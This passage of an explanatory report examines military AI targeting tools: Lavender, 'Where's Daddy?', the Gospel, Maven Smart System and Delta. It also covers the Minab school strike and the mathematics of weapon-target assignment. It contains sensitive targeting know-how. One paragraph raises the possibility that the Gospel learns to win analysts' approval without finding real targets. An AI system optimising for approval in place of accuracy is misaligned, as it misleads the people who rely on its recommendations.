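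The formula also works only if everyone on the list is a member. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he didn't consider militants. Listing a rescue worker as an operative trains the model to count rescue workers' phone habits as a sign of membership. Officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers and civil defence workers by mistake. It also flagged militants' relatives, men who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned.

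Changing phones and addresses may have been unusual in Gaza in 2022, but a year or so later the war had driven almost the entire population from their homes, and people were losing their phones or giving them to relatives. A model trained on peacetime data would raise the ratings of a great many refugees unless its developers allowed for this.

This method is reasonably well documented for the tool in Yoav's presentation, but its use in Lavender is inferred. Human Rights Watch identifies the tool in the presentation as an example of learning from positive and unlabelled data, and believes that it was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The inference is good because the officers describe the same steps, but it leaves open whether the developers estimated *c* or corrected for a biased list.

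Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher writing for Opinio Juris, instead takes the army's description to mean that people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds everyone who fits. The phone repairer could easily end up on the list under either interpretation.

### What the 10% error rate measured

Militants are a small minority in Gaza, so false alarms can make up a large share of a list of suspects, as they did with the launchers in the previous section. In an invented example, software scores 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are militants. It correctly flags 80% of the militants and wrongly flags 2% of the other men.

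| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 24,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Non-members | 9,400 | 460,600 | 470,000 |
| Total | 33,400 | 466,600 | 500,000 |

The software correctly classifies 98% of non-members, yet 9,400 of the 33,400 men it flags, or 28%, are not members. To cut that share to 10% while still finding 24,000 members, it could wrongly flag only about 2,700 men, less than 0.6% of non-members.

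The same correction doesn't apply to Lavender's reported 10%, because staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already picked. They therefore measured the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which was 28% in the invented case. With a random sample of several hundred, chance would move the result by only about three percentage points either way. If the 10% is right, 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged were wrongly flagged. The Lieber Institute at West Point, which studies the law of war, also concludes that the army may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

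But the 10% error rate may not apply to all 37,000 names. Officers said the number of names changed constantly with the threshold and peaked at 37,000. If the army took its sample when the threshold was higher, the names it added later had lower ratings and were probably wrong more often. If both figures are right, at least 33,300 of the people on the list were affiliated with Hamas in whatever sense the checkers used. If Gaza had only 30,000 militants, as in the invented case, at least 7,000 of the 37,000 would not be militants, an error rate of 19% even with perfect software. The IDF puts Hamas's strength at "tens of thousands of militants", which is too vague to settle the question.

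The result of the check depends heavily on what the checkers counted as correct. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, which one officer called "a vague boundary". Hamas ran the government, so even a traffic policeman was affiliated in a sense. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

The sample probably missed the most common error. According to a senior officer whom +972 calls B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because an operative had given his phone to his son, his older brother or a random man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. The list named a real operative, so checking his affiliation would not have revealed the mistake. The error rate for strikes was therefore probably higher than 10%, unless officers caught these cases later, as the army says its procedures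 require.

### Where's Daddy?

Bombing a listed person also requires knowing where he is. Officers told +972 that the surveillance system could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family house. Several programs then tracked thousands of listed people at once. One of them, "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when a listed man entered his home, and the officer marked the house for bombing.

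The software probably only needed to compare a phone's estimated position with a stored address and send a message when they matched, as a parent's phone app does when a child arrives at school. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but couldn't confirm any other technical details.

Officers said that the army attacked men at home because they were easier to find there than in combat. With a small change, the same program could have sent its alert when a man left his family and walked off alone. Nothing in the software favoured one alert over the other, and the army chose the one that brought in his wife and children. (The IDF told journalists that it rejects outright any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.)

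Human Rights Watch considers phone location too inaccurate for this use. Estimates based on cell towers are imprecise, and damage to Gaza's network and the lack of electricity made them less accurate. People in a war zone also often swap phones. Several officers recalled strikes on homes that the target had already left, because nobody had checked in real time.

These errors compound. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each of three conditions holds nine times in ten: the name is right, the man is carrying his own phone, and he is still in the house when the bomb lands. If the errors are independent, all three hold in only 73% of strikes. A 90% accuracy rate for names therefore can't be quoted as the accuracy of the bombing.

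### The Gospel

The Gospel recommends places as targets, unlike Lavender, which rates people. According to RUSI, the material that Israel's targeting staff combine includes drone footage, intercepted communications, open-source information and data on the movements of individuals and groups. With image recognition, soldiers could compare years of satellite pictures and find tiny changes in farmland that suggested Hamas had buried a rocket launcher or dug a tunnel. A former military leader told The Washington Post that this cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

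The algorithms produce coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a stock of targets for later strikes. The Jerusalem Post's summary describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that collects estimates from various algorithms for analysts to query. If that is right, Lavender's ratings may be one of its inputs, although +972 treats the two as separate systems.

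The inputs to these systems can be poor. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and an internal audit found that the army's software couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

We can infer some of the aims of the people who use the system from its categories of target. Human Rights Watch, drawing on media reports, lists tunnels and other military targets, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Current and former intelligence analysts say power targets are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. If that is accurate, some buildings were on the list because of a theory about civilian morale, which satellite images could not confirm. The IDF's own description is narrower and mentions only physical objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation".

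Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that the system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 operation, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. That is about 730 times the earlier rate. Yoav said that in the same operation the new digital methods had helped to produce 200 new targets in ten days, or about 20 a day. They may have been counting different things.

In earlier wars the air force had run out of targets after a few weeks, so in 2019 Israel set up a targeting directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to build up a stock in advance. Some of the increase in targets must come from their work rather than from software. An army can also raise the number of targets by accepting weaker ones, and the number alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from that.

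Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the Gospel could quickly generate hundreds of additional targets during the war that began in 2023, which let the bombing continue without interruption (republished in the NZ Herald). +972 and Local Call had already reported in November 2023 that it could generate targets "almost automatically". A former intelligence officer called the result a "mass assassination factory" (reprinted in Longreads, 2023).

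### RUSI's doubts

In an early commentary for RUSI, Sylvia argued that the Gospel was unlikely to be this capable. To produce finished targets, it would have to accept data in many formats, judge how reliable each item was, combine the data with existing records, write an actionable profile and, reportedly, estimate civilian casualties. That would have put it far ahead of any comparable system an army had deployed.

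Sylvia also doubted that commanders would trust the Gospel, because it reportedly gave no reasons for its choices. Commanders would want several people to cross-check each one, which would use up much of the time the software had saved. Sylvia thought it more likely that the software found patterns and flagged areas of interest, and people then created the targets. Armies have used computers this way for decades.

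The argument about capability was good in 2023. The argument about trust now looks weaker, because it depends on commanders relying on software only when it is sophisticated. The officers describe Lavender as a fairly ordinary scoring system with known errors, and they relied on it anyway because they were in a hurry. B. also told +972 that he trusted statistics far more than the judgment of a soldier grieving for a friend.

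Sylvia later acknowledged that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. Sylvia thought the large number of targets Israel had struck made it more plausible that people weren't fully creating each one, or at least weren't analysing each one thoroughly. RUSI's later piece still cautions that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

### The army's replies

The IDF's fullest early denial was a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF said that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" and denied that the database was a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.

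This is hard to reconcile with Yoav's talk. Human Rights Watch quotes the colonel describing a tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their suspected links to a militant group. Perhaps that tool wasn't Lavender, or the army had stopped using it by 2024. Or perhaps the army means a rating doesn't count as a prediction until an analyst has accepted it. The longer account on the IDF's website doesn't repeat the denial about prediction, though it says neither tool may be the only basis for choosing a target.

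A database can still be used to produce a list of suspects. If it has a column for ratings, anyone can sort by that column and select everyone above a threshold. The army also says that its tools don't generate intelligence that an analyst couldn't otherwise have obtained. That could be true of the phone repairer, since every fact about him was already in the files, but no analyst would have had a reason to open those files without the rating.

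The army has described its goal for the Gospel as a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and an analyst's. This would be a strong safeguard if the analyst reached a conclusion before seeing the system's recommendation. If the analyst sees it first, a match may only mean that the analyst agreed with it. RUSI notes that the army doesn't explain what happens when the two recommendations differ.

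Elliott has made the most detailed attempt to reconcile the two sides. Elliott argues that the army built these tools to help analysts and accurately describes how they were designed, but that officers began using them to validate targets after 7 October. Elliott cites the army's own figure of 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and doubts that lawyers and analysts could have checked them properly at that pace.

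The pace is good evidence of haste in general but weak evidence about Lavender. According to +972's sources, the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, long after those 100 hours. Elliott accepts that some early targets were probably known sites the army had already validated.

The officers' accounts don't agree on the timing either. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it was ending as the army approved the lists. Another said it took a few weeks for the tracking programs to include everyone Lavender had marked. This disagreement makes it hard to estimate how many of the 37,000 the army attacked because of their rating. It doesn't discredit what the officers say about the checks, since people remember dates badly, especially in wartime.

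Cox, a former military lawyer, argued in a reply to Elliott below the article that scholars should treat reports based on anonymous sources with extreme caution, and that the same facts fit an army that cares about the law and uses technology to reduce incidental harm. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also urged people not to jump to conclusions, since the army had given nobody independent access to its system. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning.

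Omand's distinction is sound, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about the software, because the hypothetical system with 9,400 false flags wasn't malfunctioning. The Israeli academic Tal Mimran says that lawyers and commanders do sometimes send machine-proposed targets back. The army could clear up a good deal by publishing how often analysts rejected each tool's suggestions. A rejection rate of one in four would make the army's account look much stronger, while a rate of one in a thousand would make it hard to believe that analysts were examining each target independently.

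### What the two systems optimise

If Lavender works like the tool in Yoav's talk, it is trained to distinguish people on the army's list from people who aren't, and its training formula has no term for whether a man lives or dies or whether Hamas loses the war. The threshold is an operating setting that officers changed. The demand for more targets came from commanders, who "really shouted at us," according to B.

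Lavender is a classifier by the test in the first section, because it rates people but doesn't choose an action. If the army decided to arrest the people on its list instead of bombing them, the phone repairer's rating would stay the same until somebody retrained the model. According to the officers, Lavender was so dangerous because of the rule people attached to it, which allowed them to bomb anyone with a high enough rating and a man's voice, subject to a check on expected civilian deaths. "Where's Daddy?" doesn't choose an action either, since it sends the same alert whenever a phone reaches an address.

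The Gospel is harder to classify because nobody outside the army knows how its developers trained it. It may just rank buildings by how closely they resemble known military sites. But if its developers trained it on which suggestions analysts accepted, it would learn what analysts approve, much as a video site learns what people click on. Selecting suggestions for their effect on an analyst would be a small step towards agency, though the effect would be the analyst's approval and not the destruction of a building. The system could also get better at winning approval without getting better at finding rocket launchers.

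The Gospel would come closer to having a combat goal if the army fed the results of strikes back into it. RUSI's later piece recommends feeding back assessments of strikes so that the models stop repeating their mistakes. Correcting wrong labels with this information would only make the Gospel a better classifier. But if the army used it to favour whatever suggestions had led to the most damaging strikes, the Gospel would propose buildings based on the expected effects of bombing them. Sylvia saw no indication that the army was trying to learn from its strikes.

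## Combining intelligence on one map: Maven Smart System and Delta

An army may have a detector's label, a radar track, an intercepted call, a satellite picture and a ten-year-old file on the same barn, but someone has to put them together to tell whether they agree. American analysts used to do much of this by hand, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different buildings. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's former head, told an interviewer in March 2026 that they spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. Intelligence fusion is meant to let analysts spend most of their time on analysis instead.

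### How fusion works

Public accounts of Maven Smart System and Delta describe what users see, not the calculations, but the textbook method is fairly simple. Suppose a drone films the truck beside the barn and locates it with a typical error of 10 metres. At about the same time, a listening station picks up a military radio 60 metres further east, with a typical error of 40 metres. The software has to determine whether the radio is in the truck.

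If both reports describe the same object, the gap between the two positions comes entirely from measurement error. Independent errors add as squares, so the typical gap would be √(10² + 40²), or about 41 metres. The actual gap is about 1.5 times that, which is not unusual, so the software treats the two reports as one object. If the gap were 200 metres, the ratio would be nearly five, and most systems would put a second object on the map. Developers or users choose the cut-off ratio. The software can merge a launcher with a passing ambulance if the cut-off is too loose, or show one truck as three if it is too strict.

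The software then averages the two positions, weighting each by one over its squared error. The drone's weight is 1/100 and the listening station's is 1/1,600, so the drone counts sixteen times as much. The combined position is only about 3.5 metres east of the drone's estimate, and its typical error is 9.7 metres, slightly less than the drone's 10.

The radio matters much more for identity. Here the usual tool is Bayes' rule:

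new odds = old odds × P(report | launcher) / P(report | not a launcher)

The detector gave the truck a 72% probability of being a launcher, or odds of about 2.6 to 1. Suppose the station would detect such a radio close to 60% of launchers and 10% of other trucks. Detecting one then multiplies the odds by six, to about 15 to 1, which raises the probability to 94%.

This multiplication is valid only if the two reports are independent. Suppose the second report came from a colleague who copied the detector's label into another database. It contains no new information, so the probability should stay at 72%, but software that counted it as new evidence would multiply the odds by six and raise the probability to 94%. Fusion software therefore needs to track where each report came from, which gets harder as the number of sources grows.

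Reports also lose value with age. A truck that drives off at 60 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after ten minutes, so tracking software widens its estimate of the error until somebody sees the truck again. A building's coordinates can remain accurate for decades, but people may start using the building for something else. If 3% of sites change their use each year, a label that nobody has checked for ten years has about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of still being right. Software could lower its confidence in a building's label over time, as it does for a truck's position. Otherwise, the ten-year-old label will look as reliable on the map as one from this morning.

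The map shows the result as an icon with a position, a type and usually the time of the last report. A user who thinks the object is worth attacking can select it and nominate it as a target, but the nomination still needs approval. The nomination keeps the icon's position and type, including any mistakes.

All these calculations are designed to estimate accurately what is where. The weighted average, for example, combines the two positions in the way that minimizes the expected squared error. It would put the truck in the same spot whether the officer planned to bomb it or tow it away.

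### Maven Smart System

Palantir took over as Maven's main industry partner soon after Google left. It builds the platform that combines the data, and other Maven systems, including the image detectors, supply some of that data. According to Manson's book, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

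The sources include drone video, several kinds of radar, signals intelligence and documents, many in formats not designed to work together. The map also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. Users can check the labels AI has given to objects, assign tasks to each other and see which weapons might reach a target. They have also used Anthropic's language model Claude to query the data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work once took eight or nine systems, "where humans were literally moving detections left and right".

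Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. He linked the latest increase to the Iran war.

The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and a related platform. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year in September. That status gives a system its own place in the Pentagon's budget, so the order signals a long-term commitment. Feinberg wanted Maven to support a wider plan to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services. A year earlier, the Government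 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding that plan.

The best-known evidence that Maven reduces staffing needs comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is impressive even for an exercise, where errors have no lethal consequences. But the comparison covers only the people in the cell. A cell of any size depends on analysts elsewhere to identify each site and notice when its use changes, and speeding up the cell doesn't give those analysts more time.

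During the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. That is one target every 86 seconds, but staff had listed targets before the war began, so they didn't have to consider each one in 86 seconds. Stanley said Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

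### Delta

Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group of Ukrainian technology enthusiasts, created an early version of Delta in 2015. David Kirichenko, writing for CEPA, compares Delta to the operations rooms of the Battle of Britain, where staff combined reports from radar, observers and gun batteries into one picture of the air battle.

In the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion, many Ukrainian units flew shop-bought drones and watched the footage on shared online feeds. Now operators behind the front watch live video in Vezha, a part of Delta, and place markers on the map where they see Russian positions or suspect that troops are hiding. Other units see the markers almost immediately. Avengers suggests further objects, but soldiers spotted and marked much of what is on the map.

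According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, troops add more than 8 million objects to the map every month, which is about three a second. The ministry doesn't say how many distinct vehicles and positions this total represents. Five drones passing over the same tank could produce five markers if the software and the operators don't match the sightings.

Delta also records what happens afterwards. In June 2026 troops logged 200,218 drone strikes, or more than 6,600 a day, almost double the 105,798 they logged in January. The count includes hits on shelters and enemy drones shot down. If the monthly total rose evenly, the first half of 2026 would come to about 920,000 strikes, more than the 820,000 reports on the results of engagements that the ministry gives for the whole of the past year, so the two totals must count different things. The ministry also rewards units for confirmed strikes,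 which gives them a reason to log every hit they can.

Since early 2026, a part of Delta called Mission Control has replaced two paper forms on which units reported their drone missions. Commanders at every level, from a company to the General Staff, can now see the results on the same dashboards.

Western armies saw how well a shared map works during the 2025 Hedgehog exercise in Estonia, which involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. Ten Ukrainian drone specialists joined the Estonian units and brought Delta with them. CEPA reports that the drone forces "eliminated" two battalions in a day. The drone crews were also some of the most experienced in the world, so Delta alone doesn't explain the result.

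Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology charity Dignitas Ukraine, told CEPA that Palantir has great visualisation tools but Delta is better at collecting data. Palantir's software is mostly for command centres with strong internet, while Delta can work offline. Shipovich has helped show Delta to foreign officers, so she is not neutral, but her comparison fits the history of the two systems. Ukrainian volunteers built Delta so that soldiers could share what they had just seen. Palantir built Maven Smart System to connect sensors and databases that the US government already had, so it can show an officer in Florida a building in Iran that nobody in the room has looked at before.

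The two designs tend to produce different errors. A wrong marker in Delta will often come from a poor view through a drone's camera, and another drone may correct it within the hour. In Maven, the error may come from a file that some agency opened before the officer using it had left school. (A Ukrainian marker on a fixed position can also go out of date, but the people most likely to notice are a few kilometres away.)

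### The school at Minab

In satellite images from 2013, the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood in the same compound as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 showed people playing in the schoolyard. These dates come from CNN reporting that 袁 (2026) summarised for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*.

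Other changes were visible from above. The watchtowers near the building were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink, according to *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times article in The Nightly.

An American analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops its targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but no one updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule.

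As a fusion problem, this was a failure to match two reports about the same building. A person who had seen both would have quickly realised that they contradicted each other.

According to CNN's three sources, MIDB and MARS also gave the military a more general warning that information on Iranian targets needed updating before anyone used it. Senior officers received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", according to the sources quoted in Reed (2026), *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the alerts appeared inside the platform that staff use to develop targets.

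Commanders went ahead anyway, for "expediency". In the last stage before the war, and for weeks after it began, Pentagon leaders kept pressing officers to supply targets quickly. In the time they had, officers and analysts updated the targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. This priority made sense for protecting those forces, and information on mobile targets goes out of date fastest, but it left fixed sites with their old labels, some of them ten years old.

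On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. The Nightly reports that the "target coding" the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command labelled the school building itself as a military target. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound.

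Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of 168 children and 14 adults. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175. Independent counts are lower. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, lists at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded in an assessment it updated in October, and Amnesty counts 156 dead, including more than 120 children. The lower figures are probably more reliable, since two independent organisations reached nearly the same total, but most of the dead were children on every count.

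In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission described the school as clearly identifiable and found no evidence that anyone was using it for military purposes.

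It also concluded that the failure to check went beyond negligence, because the US acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The reported warnings about old data support this conclusion. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that, according to the mission, the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Press reports about the American inquiry focus on the outdated record of a naval base. Both accounts could be right if planners believed that the commander was at the base and that the school building was part of it.

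The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to an American official, the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had hit the school. Members of Congress said that a general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command then held on to it. Cohen found in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An official replied that the investigation was meant to replace this review and had taken longer because the failures went back years.

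Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Most of what outsiders know about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may work for organisations that want the blame to fall elsewhere. But the officials agree about the outdated record, and satellite images support them.

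### What Maven is reported to have done

Officials at first thought AI was an unlikely cause of the Minab school strike, but in September Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the investigation had found a chain of failures, including misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

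Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

These statements could all be true. If the database listed the building as part of an IRGC base, and commanders wanted to strike IRGC bases, software that recommended the building was working as its makers intended. Palantir's denial is reasonable if "fault" means a malfunction, but less convincing if a targeting platform should detect that a label is ten years old and that recent pictures of the building show a playground.

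The word "recommended" is also ambiguous. Maven may have copied an existing entry from a list to the map, which would have added almost nothing to the old record. Or it may have picked this building out of thousands and ranked it highly, which may have made the building look like a better target than the record alone did. An officer might easily have taken that ranking as a sign that the target had been checked. Publishing the inquiry could show which happened.

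On either reading, no machine was aiming at a school. The record that reached Central Command described a military building, and the software passed that description on. If somebody had corrected the record, the recommendation would presumably have disappeared, but only because the output depended on the input, as a spam filter's does. To pass the test for agency, Maven would have had to choose the building because of what the missiles would do there. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that its recommendation depended on whether the building was full of children or empty.

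The people involved had a combat goal, which was to damage the IRGC. Hitting the school didn't advance that goal, and the missile that killed the children could have been used on the base. So Minab is poor evidence that people build machines with harmful goals. A wrong label, accurate weapons and commanders who had decided not to wait for a check were enough to cause the disaster.

### Speed as an objective

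Critics can fairly object that this lets the system's makers off too lightly. On their view, the system was designed to produce many targets quickly with few people, and the checks disappeared because they interfered with this goal, even though nobody asked for a machine that hits schools. CSIS lists the Pentagon's slowness in striking targets among the problems that Maven Smart System was meant to solve, and officials measure its success in the same terms. Stanley called the result "magic on the battlefield" after citing 13,000 targets in 38 days, Harper reports.

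Rough arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to re-check an old site against recent images and other databases. A thousand sites would take 2,000 hours. The 2,000 staff of the old Iraq cell could have finished in an hour, though most of them had other jobs and would not have been free to help. A cell of 20 people working 12-hour shifts would need more than eight days. Even if a small team can nominate a thousand targets in a day, it cannot check them properly in that time.

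Striking more sites also leads to more mistaken strikes, even if the software adds no errors. If one in 500 listed sites is actually a school or clinic, an army that strikes 100 sites a day will hit a school or clinic about every five days, and one that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about two every day.

However, a slower army working from the same database could have hit the same school. Old records were a problem long before Maven, and target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early days, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. But he saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

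The strongest point in the software's favour is that, if CNN's sources are right, the databases flagged the old records and people chose to bypass the warnings. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That is possible in principle, because analysts could use the time saved on gathering data to check it, but at the start of the Iran war commanders seem to have used most of that time to pursue more targets.

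The critics are therefore right that speed was an objective and that it mattered at Minab. But the objective came mainly from command, and the system's design contributed by making it easy to nominate a target and easy to ignore a warning. It is less clear whether a formal check was also removed. The Decoder reports that nobody has established publicly whether Central Command asked for the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

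Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Some targeting experts want software to compare each site automatically with public services like Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. This shouldn't be hard to build, since a classifier that looks for playgrounds at supposed military sites would work much like one that looks for launchers. But commanders at Minab already had a warning that the data was old, so another alert would help only if it held up the strike until someone had reviewed it.

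## Matching weapons to targets

A commander with several targets and several weapons has to decide which weapon to use against which target. Operations researchers have expressed this decision as a formula since the 1950s, and it is the most explicit combat objective in the kill chain. A detector's training formula measures labelling errors, and a fusion formula measures how far estimated positions are from the true ones. The weapon-assignment formula measures how much of the enemy's valuable property survives.

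### The weapon-target assignment problem

Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard version. The planner wants to minimise

Σ_i V_i × Π_j (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

V_i is the value of target *i*, a number that people choose. The probability that one weapon of type *j* destroys target *i* is p_ij, so the target survives that weapon with probability 1 − p_ij. The number of weapons of type *j* sent to target *i* is x_ij, the only quantity the software can change. The symbol Π_j means multiplying the survival probabilities for all the weapons sent to one target, and Σ_i means adding up the results for all the targets. The total is the target value that the planner should expect to remain. Each x_ij must be a whole number, and the plan can't use more weapons than the army has.

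Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others. It also produces diminishing returns. If each weapon has an even chance of destroying the target, the first removes half of the target's expected value and the second only a quarter.

Adding up the targets' values assumes that each target's value doesn't depend on what happens to the others, which is often false. Missile launchers are worth much less to an enemy who has lost the fuel store, but this formula gives a launcher the same value either way.

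### Two weapons and two targets

Suppose the first target is worth 10 and the second is worth 6. Weapon A has a 0.8 chance of destroying the first and a 0.7 chance of destroying the second. Weapon B has a 0.5 chance of destroying either. Sending A to the first target and B to the second leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5.0. The table shows the expected surviving value for every plan that uses both weapons, and how it changes if a commander raises the second target's value to 20.

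| Plan | Second target worth 6 | Second target worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A to first, B to second | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| B to first, A to second | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Both to first | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| Both to second | 10.9 | 13.0 |

The first plan is best at a value of 6, and the swap is best at 20. The weapons are the same in both cases, and so is the solver, the program that searches for the best plan.

A is the better weapon against both targets, so the choice depends on where its advantage over B adds more value. Against the first target, A adds 0.3 to the chance of success, which is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. Against the second, it adds 0.2, which is worth 1.2 if the target's value is 6 and 4 if it is 20. A therefore goes to the first target and B to the second until the second target's value passes 15, when they swap. If that value passes about 33, both weapons go to the second target.

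The target values are therefore operating settings that bring the command objective into the formula. They can also bring in mistakes. If a database lists a school as a naval building, the school will probably receive a naval building's value, and the formula will count its destruction as progress.

### Why large cases are hard

Two weapons and two targets allow only four plans, but 20 different weapons and 20 targets allow 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

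Shortcuts can go wrong because the usefulness of each weapon depends on what else is going to the same target. One obvious shortcut is to repeatedly make the single assignment that removes the most value. If the second target is worth 12, following this shortcut means sending A there first, which removes 8.4, and then sending B to the first target, which leaves a total value of 8.6. Sending A to the first target and B to the second would have left only 8.0.

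Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly, and such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. But typical cases can be much easier than the worst ones. In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods solved cases with up to 80 of each exactly, and came very close to the best plan for 200 of each within seconds.

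In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) solved an assignment problem with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Their method treats each possible group of weapons for a target as a "pattern". It starts with a small set of patterns and adds another only if a calculation shows that it could improve the plan, so the computer doesn't have to examine most patterns.

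Planning several rounds of fire is harder than planning one. In what militaries call "shoot-look-shoot", a force fires some of its weapons, sees which targets survived and assigns the rest. With 100 targets, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of survivors after the first round, and a perfect plan would need a response to each. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by planning over a limited horizon and replanning when results come in.

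For a single round, bad inputs are now a bigger problem than slow computers. In the original example, if A's true chance against the first target is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the swap is the better plan, but a solver given 0.8 will return the worse one with no sign of the error.

### What is public about real tools

The formulas in the best-known military tools are not public. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) blame security requirements and commercial secrecy for the lack of technical detail about military planning software in general.

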